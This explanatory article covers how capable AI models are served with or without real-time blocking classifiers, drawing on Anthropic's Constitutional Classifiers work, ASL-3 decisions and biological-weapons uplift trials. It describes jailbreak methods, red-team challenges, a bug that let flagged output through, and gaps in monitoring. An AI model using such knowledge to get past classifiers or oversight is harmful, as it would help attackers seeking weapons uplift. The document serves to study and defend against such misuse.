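# Serving capable AI models without real-time blocking classifiers

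## What does it mean to serve a model without a real-time blocking classifier?

A real-time blocking classifier is a separate AI model that scores what a person sends to a main AI model, and what the main model writes back, during their exchange. If the content falls in a forbidden area, such as the production of biological weapons, the classifier cuts the answer off. Developers of highly capable models use classifiers as one of several layers of protection. They also serve some models, users and kinds of request without one, usually deliberately and occasionally by mistake.

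Classifiers add to an older protection, refusal training, in which the developer trains the main model to decline harmful requests. People get around refusal training with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to answer anyway. The most worrying kind is the universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, points out that such a method in effect turns a guarded model into an unguarded one. In the paper's automated tests, a model with refusal training alone refused only about one in seven jailbreak attempts.

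Claude Opus 4, launched in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic released with these classifiers. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed rules, requires stronger safeguards when models reach certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. The baseline safeguards, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), include refusal training. ASL-3 adds classifiers and tighter security against theft of the model's weights (its numerical parameters). The relevant threshold concerned models that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

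In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had turned on the stronger safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3. It did not claim that the model had crossed this line. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic later credited the ASL-3 standard with pushing it to develop classifiers of this quality.

### One exchange through a guarded system

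Suppose a user asks a Claude model a question about microbiology. In the design Sharma and colleagues describe, an input classifier first scores how likely the question is to be harmful. If the score passes a set threshold, the exchange ends before the main model produces anything. Otherwise, the main model starts to write, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a second classifier scores the output as it appears.

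A half-finished answer is hard to score because the opening of a dangerous protocol may look just like the opening of a textbook chapter. The output classifier therefore estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful from the part generated so far. If t₁, …, t_T are the tokens of a complete answer and y = 1 means that the complete answer is harmful, the classifier estimates p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_k) after k tokens. The system stops the stream at the first k for which this estimate exceeds the threshold. The user may have seen some of the answer by then.

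During training, the researchers penalise the classifier at every token for the gap between its estimate and the true label of the full answer. But stopping is irreversible, so a single false spike in the score can cut off a harmless answer, however low the later scores are. The researchers therefore gradually replace the estimate at each token with the highest estimate up to that token. The switch is complete three-quarters of the way through training, and by then they penalise any spike that the full answer does not justify.

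A high score also has no effect unless the surrounding software acts on it. Anthropic paid outside attackers to try to break an early version of the system, and one of them seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The cause was a programming error that let the system keep sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

Some attacks produce answers that look harmless without the question, so a classifier that sees only the output misses them. A later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt that led to it. The work was then split into two stages. The first stage uses less compute and screens all traffic, passing anything doubtful to a more accurate second stage. In one version, about a tenth of the traffic went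 on to the second stage. Because a flag at the first stage only triggers another check, the researchers could set the first stage's threshold low without refusing more users.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the main model computes internally as it writes. "Separate model" is therefore slightly imprecise, since part of the classifier now runs on the main model's own internal states. The classifier still serves the same function, which is to provide a way to end the exchange that doesn't depend on the main model's trained tendency to refuse.

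What the user sees when a classifier declines a request depends on the product. Software developers use Claude through an API, which lets their programs send requests to the model. They get a normal response rather than an error, with the stop reason "refusal". On current models the response also names the policy area concerned, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warned developers that refusals would come without an explanation and would continue until they removed or changed the refused turn. If a filter on Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped a conversation in the chat app, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* suggested rewording the message, sending feedback, or continuing with the older Sonnet 4.

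### Written rules, synthetic examples and a threshold

The "constitution" behind Constitutional Classifiers is a list of rules in ordinary language that names categories of content to block and to allow. In the chemical-weapons example that Sharma and colleagues publish, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. For Opus 4, Anthropic used three categories: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be permissible but bear on the threat.

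The researchers then generate the training data. They have a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, write questions across all the categories, followed by both harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in known jailbreak styles, and they have a model invent further attacks. They also add harmless material so that the classifier learns what ordinary use looks like. Finally, they fine-tune a language model (train an existing one further) on the labelled data.

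One advantage of this method is speed. If the danger changes, the researchers can edit the rules and generate new data without waiting for examples of real misuse. But relying on written rules also limits what a classifier covers. It blocks a danger missing from the rules only if that danger happens to resemble something they include.

The classifier outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system blocks an exchange. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful exchanges but also more harmless ones. No threshold can block every harmful exchange and allow every harmless one unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly, which seems unlikely in biology, where a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask some of the same questions.

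Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, such as at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They then searched for the pair of input and output thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Their early prototype, which put robustness first, would have refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat site, compared with an added 0.38 percentage points for a later system. The threshold does not explain the whole difference, because the later system also had a longer list of permitted content, more varied training data and a narrower subject.

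"This model has a classifier" is therefore a fairly weak claim. A classifier with a very high threshold would block almost nothing. Even a well-tuned one can be bypassed. Anthropic has built an automated attack system that matched or beat the best attacks submitted by humans against three generations of the company's biological-weapons classifiers.

### Blocking, logging and rerouting

Some classifiers flag content without blocking it. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* lists detection models that flag content separately from filters that may block a response. A company can therefore truthfully report that it runs classifiers on all its traffic even if none of them can block a response.

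Offline monitoring, which means reviewing exchanges after they have happened, is the main example of a check that does not block. Nobody is waiting for a reply, so the developer can use slower and more expensive models, and these can outperform the real-time ones, as Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains. But the user already has the answer by then, and how much this matters depends on the danger. Detection in the second week may still come in time if a weapons project needs months of advice, but it helps only against later attackers if one answer is enough to do the damage.

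Developers also run classifiers in "shadow" mode before they rely on them. A classifier in shadow mode examines real conversations but doesn't affect them, so it gives no protection. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest system this way on live traffic and found that it would flag 0.05% of exchanges.

Rerouting is less clear-cut. A narrow set of higher-risk requests to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 either "fall back to a less capable model" or get no answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Rerouting withholds the stronger model's answer, but whether it amounts to a block depends on how much the weaker model can help an attacker. If it can help very little, rerouting protects about as well as blocking and inconveniences honest users less. But if the developer has underestimated the weaker model, the attacker still gets useful help.

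### Without a classifier against what?

A classifier targets a particular danger, so "without a classifier" is incomplete until someone specifies the danger. Developers specify it with a threat model, an explicit description of who might do harm, with what help from the AI model, by what route, and on what scale.

The threat model behind Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers concerns people without expert training who want to make and use a weapon. Anthropic expects the work to take them weeks to months and to require dozens of questions. The worry is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with their other resources alone. Sharma and colleagues argue that significant uplift of this kind requires three things. The model's answers must be reliably accurate, because novices cannot check them. The model must help with the vast majority of the questions that come up. And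 its help must be detailed and specific, beyond general knowledge.

Uplift has a second meaning in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers real cases of misuse. There it means how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. An experiment before release can measure uplift in the first sense, but measuring it in the second requires investigating what attackers did, and the result also depends on their choice of targets and their luck.

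These assumptions explain much of the safeguards' design. If an attacker needs dozens of good answers, a universal jailbreak is a much bigger problem than a trick that works once. For the same reason, the ASL-3 measures do not aim to keep single, commonly available facts secret, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

Anthropic acknowledges where its assumptions could be wrong. A novice might get a good plan from a short session and carry it out over the following months without further help from AI. The company provisionally left this possibility out of its main analysis and conceded that its protection is lower where a small amount of guidance is enough. It considers such threats less likely than the ones it focused on, but says it is uncertain about this.

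Whether a model is served without a real-time blocking classifier can depend on the type of misuse, as Claude Opus 4 showed at its launch. The ASL-3 standard concerned all four CBRN categories, but Anthropic initially aimed the classifiers only at biological weapons. Anthropic later explained that it chose biology as a major initial focus because the consequences could be so severe. When it announced the new safeguards, it also said they were not meant to address problems unrelated to CBRN weapons. So at launch, the model had a dedicated classifier against a novice seeking a known biological weapon but no ASL-3 classifier against someone planning a cyberattack, for which Anthropic relied on refusal training and its more general safety measures.

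Protection can also differ by deployment surface, the route by which people reach a model, such as a chat app, an API, a cloud platform, a contractor's platform or the developer's internal tools. It can differ even between products with the same weights. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 by invitation and Claude Fable 5 more widely. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the two as having identical weights but Fable 5 as having the broader set of blocking classifiers. A claim that a model is guarded therefore needs to specify the threat, the surface, the user and probably the date.

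### Six ways to end up without one

A capable model can run without a blocking classifier, for at least some threat, in six situations.

1. The developer judges the model too weak to need one. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 while it put Opus 4 under ASL-3, because Sonnet 4 did noticeably worse on weapons-related tests. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), the company argued that models in the ASL-2 group add little catastrophic risk even if an attacker has full access to them. Membership of that group changes with each generation. Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's faster and cheaper line, was in it in February 2026, but its successor Haiku 5.5 carries classifiers.

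2. The threat lies outside the classifier's scope. Cyberattack was in this position when Opus 4 launched. Novel biological and chemical weapons, ones that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, were in a similar position in February 2026. The only safeguard that Anthropic then listed against them was continued monitoring of what its models can do, with classifiers as a possible later step. The classifiers for known weapons may well have caught some of the same requests, but Anthropic did not count on them for this purpose.

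3. The user has an exemption, which is permission for a vetted person or organisation to use the model with a classifier switched off. Scientists with legitimate work on dangerous pathogens are the obvious candidates, since the classifier would otherwise keep interrupting them. When it introduced exemptions, Anthropic reserved the right to turn the classifiers back on if it saw signs of misuse.

4. The model is under test. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do have to remove the safeguards, or they will end up measuring the safeguards. In one trial that Anthropic reports, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed.

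5. The classifier is off by mistake. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had switched off the logging too, so no offline review could pick up what the classifiers had missed.

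6. The weights are public. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, and nothing obliges them to run a classifier alongside it. Anthropic gives a version of this point as its reason for protecting weights against theft: whoever obtains them could use the model without the deployment safeguards. A developer that publishes its weights puts every user in that position. It can still attach a classifier to its own hosted version, but it cannot add one to the copies that people have already downloaded.

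## When is a model judged too weak to need a classifier?

Anthropic argues that its weaker models can go without classifiers because these models would add little risk even if an attacker got a full answer to every question. An attacker with a universal jailbreak could realistically get such answers from a model protected only by refusal training.

Suppose N people attempt an attack. Each succeeds with probability p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, and each success does harm H. The model then adds expected harm of about N × (p₁ − p₀) × H, and a classifier that denies help to half of these people removes about half of that harm. If p₁ is barely above p₀, the classifier prevents little harm but still uses computing power and interrupts some honest users.

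A pandemic could kill millions of people, so H is large and p₁ − p₀ must be tiny for the product to be small. No experiment can measure a difference that fine. Developers instead measure how much a model helps with a substitute task and set a threshold for that help. The argument from limited capability therefore depends on how well the substitute task represents the real one and on where the threshold is set.

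For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold is significant help to novices. It could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached this threshold, a version of which it now calls CB-1. The system card for the Claude 4 models (the developer's published account of pre-release tests) adds that Anthropic compares success with what people could achieve using the tools of 2023. Without a fixed date, uplift would get harder to show every year, simply because AI help was becoming part of ordinary internet use.

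There is less evidence for chemistry than for biology. In May 2025, Anthropic ran no chemical-weapons tests of its own and drew on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The chemical and biological weapons tests it summarised in February 2026 were nearly all about biology.

### The models on each side of the line

In February 2026, the ASL-3 group consisted of Opus 4, every later Opus model, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. The ASL-2 group consisted of Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5, Opus 3, Haiku 3.5 and older models less capable than Sonnet 4. A model derived from another, for example by further training for one customer, stayed in the same group as the original model.

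Anthropic supported the division by comparing test results. When it had not run a test on a group's leading model, or that model had not done best, it gave the score of another model in the group.

| Test | ASL-2 group | ASL-3 group | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day planning trial | Sonnet 4: 42%, or 1.70 times the control group | Opus 4: 63%, or 2.53 times the control group | ASL-3 threshold: 2.8 times |
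| Conversations with biosecurity experts | Sonnet 4: some improvement, too little to increase harm | Opus 4: substantially increased risk in parts of the process | Experts' judgement |
| Virology task 1 | Haiku 4.5: 0.76 | Sonnet 4.5: 0.89 | ASL-3 threshold: 0.8 |
| Virology task 2 | Sonnet 4: 0.635 | Opus 4.6: 0.912 | ASL-3 threshold: 0.8 |
| Virology questions with images | Sonnet 3.7: 0.397 | Opus 4.6: 0.483 | Human experts: 0.221 |
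| Four sets of laboratory-biology questions | Sonnet 4: near human level on three, well below on one | Opus 4.6: above human level on all four | Human experts |

The ASL-3 group scores higher in every row, though sometimes not by much. Even the weaker group beats human experts by a wide margin on the image questions, so that test shows a trend but can't by itself show that a model is safe. The virology tasks, in which a model works through a multi-step process with software tools, are more informative. In the system card, Anthropic said that a score below 0.5 on these tasks would rule out the dangerous capability, a score above 0.8 would count as evidence for it, and anything in between would call for further evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 when Anthropic first tested it, both in the middle range.

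Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, close to the upper line. It appears nowhere else in the comparison, so on each of the other tests it either did no better than the model shown or wasn't tested. Its place in the ASL-2 group looks less secure than Sonnet 4's, at least on the published numbers.

### The two-day planning trial

The planning trial comes closest to testing what matters, because it compares weapons plans by people with an unguarded Claude to plans by people with only the internet. Anthropic recruited 8 to 10 people for each group through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor. The Claude group could use its extended reasoning mode and research tool, but Anthropic gave them no hints on how to use either. Deloitte, a consultancy with biosecurity staff, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

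The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%, and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Uplift is a model group's score divided by the control group's. Calculated from the unrounded scores, it was 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. The previous model, Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift of 1.53 times, so Sonnet 4 was a fairly small step up.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with access to the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical errors than the control group, though every participant in both groups made some. It also describes a similar 2023 experiment by other researchers, in which access to a language model made no statistically significant difference to participants' plans.

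Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. It derived these thresholds from an analysis of real attacks and then applied a similar standard to written plans, which it considered cautious because planning is easier than doing. With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 times means an average score of 70%, while 5 times would mean 125%, which is impossible. Anthropic also gave an alternative upper threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was impossible too, since the difference could not exceed 0.75. The trial could therefore show that a model was below the lower threshold, but not that one was above the upper threshold.

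### How close was each model to the threshold?

At face value, the published ranges put Sonnet 4's score between 31% and 53% and Opus 4's between 50% and 76%. Dividing by 25% gives an uplift of about 1.2 to 2.1 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.0 to 3.0 times for Opus 4, so only Opus 4's range includes 2.8.

How much this is worth depends on what "±" means, which Anthropic does not define where it reports the trial. There are two obvious alternatives to a ready-made margin of error for the average:

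- It could be a standard deviation, which describes how much individual participants differed. In a group of nine, the average is then more certain than the range suggests. A 95% interval for Opus 4 would run from about 53% to 73%, or 2.1 to 2.9 times the control score.
- It could be a standard error, which already describes uncertainty about the average but covers only about two-thirds of the likely values. The 95% intervals would then be much wider, at roughly 1.3 to 3.7 times for Opus 4 and 0.7 to 2.7 times for Sonnet 4.

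Opus 4's interval contains the threshold on either reading, and Sonnet 4's stays below it, if only just in the second case.

These calculations treat the control score as exactly 25%, although it also has a range. If the control group's true average were 12%, Sonnet 4's 42% would be an uplift of 3.5 times, well above the threshold. If it were 38%, Opus 4's uplift would fall to about 1.7 times. If "±" is a standard deviation, both extremes are unlikely, and counting the uncertainty in both groups gives rough 95% intervals of 1.1 to 2.5 times for Sonnet 4 and 1.7 to 3.7 times for Opus 4. If it is a standard error, we can't tell from the trial with any confidence which side of the threshold either model is on.

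The ranking of the two models is more reliable than how far their uplift figures are from 2.8. Both figures use the same control score, so an unusually weak or strong control group would move them in the same direction, but Opus 4's group would still have scored 1.5 times as high as Sonnet 4's.

The participants behind Sonnet 4's figure used an early version of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released. The company planned more testing and did not expect the result to change its decision. The same 42% and 1.70 times appear in the Risk Report nine months later, so the published evidence for the released model still came from the early version.

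### Why Opus 4 got classifiers anyway

Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 even though its estimated uplift, 2.53, was below the threshold of 2.8. Most of Anthropic's tests are meant to rule out a dangerous capability, and a model gets the lighter safeguards only if the company is confident that it falls short of the threshold. Anthropic can apply the heavier safeguards without proof that a model has crossed it. Opus 4's estimate was too close to the threshold, and the groups too small, at perhaps nine people each, for Anthropic to be confident.

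Other results were mixed. After three days of conversations with the models, Deloitte's experts saw a substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the process, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one virology task, just over the threshold, and 0.72 on the other. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. However, it beat human experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, no more than Sonnet 4 and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's threshold for this test was 27, although it considered the human grading unreliable.

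The size of the possible harm also counted. In Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a *TIME* article from launch week, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested that a novice might be able to make something like COVID with the model's help. He compared this with other terrorist methods that might kill ten or a hundred people. When the possible harm is that much larger, even a modest chance that the model has crossed the capability threshold can justify a classifier.

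The timing was also partly a matter of convenience. After Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to have the stronger protections ready for its next leading model, whether or not it had shown by then that they were necessary, partly so that it could start finding faults in the new system. It also kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring. In February 2026, the model's successors were still under ASL-3, and Anthropic still had "high uncertainty" about whether any of them met the threshold.

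Precaution is reasonable at this level of uncertainty, but it affects how an outsider should read the labels. ASL-2 is a stronger claim than ASL-3, because it means the developer has checked and is satisfied that the model falls short of the capability threshold.

### Cheaper tests for later models

Planning trials take time, graders and dozens of paid participants, and Anthropic does not repeat them for every model. Since the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 for any model with similar or greater general capabilities, and it uses automated tests to judge similarity. The February comparison therefore gives Opus 4's planning score in the column for Opus 4.6, a considerably stronger model. Anthropic had already decided to guard Opus 4.6, so a trial would not have changed its safeguards.

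In February, Anthropic reserved the expensive human trials for models below the frontier, where the result could decide between ASL-2 and ASL-3. By the autumn, it had a cheaper way of handling these models too. Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, took only automated tests. Anthropic (2026) reported in its online summary of model evaluations that, on four of these tests, the model scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5 but below Opus 5. Anthropic then treated Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1 and applied the filters. It said it skipped the human trials because the model is not at the frontier. The decision also makes sense because a developer that plans to apply the stronger safeguards anyway doesn't need expensive evidence that it could do without them.

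The argument that a model is too weak to need a classifier now applies to few new models. In September 2025, only the Opus 4 family had Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers. A year later, Anthropic treated Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1, so it was unwilling to serve even Haiku 5.5, its smallest new model, without classifiers.

Automated tests also become less informative as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* reports that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk have rapidly saturated, meaning that models score near the maximum. A saturated test can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one or support a claim that a model is weak. Developers who rely on such tests will therefore tend to err towards using classifiers, provided that they require evidence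 that a model is weak before leaving them off, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.

Anthropic has also used its older unguarded models to limit suspected misuse. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026), a trade-press article, reports that the company restricted accounts it suspected of misuse to weaker models such as Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. This is sensible if those models are too weak to help much, but if that judgement is wrong, it steers the most worrying users towards the models with the least protection. The article also describes a user at a military research institute who, after Claude refused a request, tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs. The user evidently expected some help from those models, but the attempt doesn't show how much they gave.

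### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets a similar threshold, which it calls "High". A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits to having safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model. The commitment specifies a result, so a classifier is one way to meet it.

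OpenAI has also used the label as a precaution. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic reasoned the same way about Opus 4. As with Anthropic's label, "High" can therefore mean either that OpenAI has found the capability or that it has not been able to rule it out.

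Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company's evaluators set alert thresholds below these levels, so that a model prompts a response before anyone has shown that it has reached a critical level. Anthropic leaves room for error by requiring confidence that a model is below its threshold. Either method works only if the margin is wider than the error in the tests.

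Outsiders have had more evidence to check from Anthropic than from other developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers, listed the bioweapons planning trial for Anthropic and no human uplift trial for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

None of the tests in Anthropic's February comparison put anyone in a laboratory, so they did not measure whether a person could turn a good plan into a weapon. Laboratory work depends on what biologists call tacit knowledge, skills that are hard to write down, such as recognising by eye when cells are unhealthy. If novices cannot get past this barrier, a model that writes excellent plans may still add little risk.

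Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in 2024, with eight participants and fairly basic procedures, and saw no uplift. Both groups did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than many experts had thought. But the trial was too small to settle whether the model provides uplift or how much tacit knowledge matters.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they brought 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, which included Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers.

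The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

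Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with AI models greatly lowering the success rate, having no effect, or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

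Other measures were more favourable to AI help. Among participants with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also grew cells about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

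That upper limit is close to Anthropic's 2.8, but Anthropic's figure is a ratio of scores for a whole plan, while the researchers' estimate is a ratio of success rates for a single task. Gains on single tasks could multiply over a long project. If AI help multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. There was no sign of this in the trial, where the pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.3, though that estimate also had a wide range.

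The participants' experience suggests why the models helped only modestly. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, and novices may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

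Planning trials and laboratory trials leave out different parts of an attack. A planning trial covers every step of acquiring a weapon but doesn't test practical skill, access to materials or the persistence to keep going for months, so it probably overstates what a novice could do with a model's help. The laboratory trial tests practical skill directly, but Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and equipment, simplified some tasks and separated steps that an attacker would have to combine. Their participants could use the models only during sessions and had four hours of training in how to use them. A determined attacker might get more out of the same models, and later models are stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

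The laboratory result gives some support to the argument that models of mid-2025 were too weak to need classifiers. The support is strongest for Sonnet 4, which also ranked below Opus 4 in the planning trial and in the experts' judgement. The result does not show that Opus 4 could have done without classifiers, because the laboratory trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds and so cannot rule out the help that Anthropic was worried about. It offers no direct evidence on Haiku 4.5, which was not available when the trial ended in August 2025.

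## What protection remains without a classifier?

Other safeguards matter mainly if Anthropic is wrong about its weaker models, or if a stronger model runs without a classifier. In February 2026, Anthropic listed four for its ASL-2 models: usage policies and their enforcement, refusal training, checks on fine-tuning, and channels for reporting problems. Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data and monitor conversations offline.

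### Refusals, training data and fine-tuning

Refusal training is the only one of these safeguards that responds to a request as it arrives. It needs no second model and is present wherever the main model is deployed. It should stop most people who ask openly and give up when the model declines. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found that models answer some malicious requests even without a jailbreak (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025).

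Refusal training is weak against someone willing to look for a jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in February that many highly effective universal jailbreaks were easy to find with an internet search and could get around the refusals of most current models that lacked classifiers. An attacker would therefore need no skill at jailbreaking.

This problem persists as models become more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The developer's effort on defences, which includes better refusal training, mattered most. AISI attributes some of the recent progress in biology safeguards to newer methods such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers.

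Developers can also remove dangerous data before training. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model never acquired, so this protection could withstand both jailbreaks and theft of the weights. AISI reports early evidence that leaving out certain harmful sources can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving benign ones, but says it is unclear how targeted or effective the technique can be in practice. A model with web access might also look up some of what its developer left out. In AISI's tests, models given only high-level instructions found specialised biological data in online databases. A developer who discovers a new danger after training cannot use this method on the finished model.

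Fine-tuning checks protect the model's refusal training. A customer who trains a model further on their own examples can weaken its refusals, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic filters the examples for harmful content, then runs automated tests of whether the model still refuses what it should. It switches these checks off in a very small number of individually negotiated cases, limited to especially low-risk uses involving company personnel. The checks can keep a customised model about as safe as the original, but they don't stop a jailbreak that already works on the original.

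### Bans, reports and offline monitoring

A usage policy won't deter someone who is planning mass murder, but it gives the developer grounds to close that person's account after noticing the misuse. A ban cannot take back answers the user already has, so it helps most against people who still need many more.

Anthropic bans users on a large scale. Between July and December 2025, banned users filed about 52,000 appeals, and the company reversed 1,700 bans, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub. That is about 3% of appeals. These figures don't show how many dangerous users Anthropic missed or how many banned users came back under another name.

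We have better evidence that investigators sometimes find the right people. Anthropic's September threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven categories. The radio station WDBO (2026) reported that the cases included attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic says it stopped the activity in every case it describes and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. But the report covers only cases the company caught, so we can't tell from it what share of all cases they represent.

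User reports are most useful when an honest user stumbles on a dangerous answer. An attacker with a working jailbreak has good reason not to report it, so Anthropic also pays people to find and report jailbreaks. It offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak in May 2025 and up to $45,000 by February 2026. More than 100 people a month were taking part. However, participants test their attacks on eight biology questions that the classifiers would normally block, so the programme is much better at finding weaknesses in the classifiers than at protecting models without them.

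Offline monitoring can catch what refusal training lets through, so it could substitute for a classifier. In May 2025, Anthropic planned to use it to spot jailbreaks in real use and perhaps measure how often people discovered them. By February 2026, the company had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring for biological misuse because it had not found the method "actionable enough to prioritize".

Anthropic published no figures to support this decision, which concerned its ASL-3 models. If classifiers were already stopping most of the dangerous exchanges, reviewers may have had little to find among the false alarms. That reason would not apply to a model without a classifier, where monitoring might be the main way to discover that someone had got past the model's refusals. But the four protections Anthropic listed for its ASL-2 models do not include offline monitoring.

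Anthropic has since returned to detecting misuse after the fact, though with a different emphasis. The October 2026 update of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of having a system by January 2027 that investigates misuse across many users with little or no human involvement. The first version will look for cyberattacks on some of its products. For safety reasons, Anthropic is also changing how it retains data for certain future models, which matters because reviewers need records.

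### How much a classifier adds

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues ran automated jailbreak attempts against a Claude model with and without classifiers. The success rate was 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them, so the classifiers stopped roughly 95% of the attempts that got past refusal training. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Fixed sets of attacks tend to overstate how well a defence works, because real attackers adapt. Sharma and colleagues therefore also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, with prizes of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of work, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But this prototype would have refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so we can infer little from the result about a classifier with an acceptable refusal rate.

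Anthropic then held a public challenge with a different system and eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Those four took at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. An automatic grader scored their answers, and on the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback. A novice with a real weapons project would have no such grader. However, Anthropic cautioned that its production classifiers are smaller than those in the challenge and designed to raise fewer false alarms, so they may be easier to beat.

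Cunningham and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of later systems, again using eight questions about CBRN weapons. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

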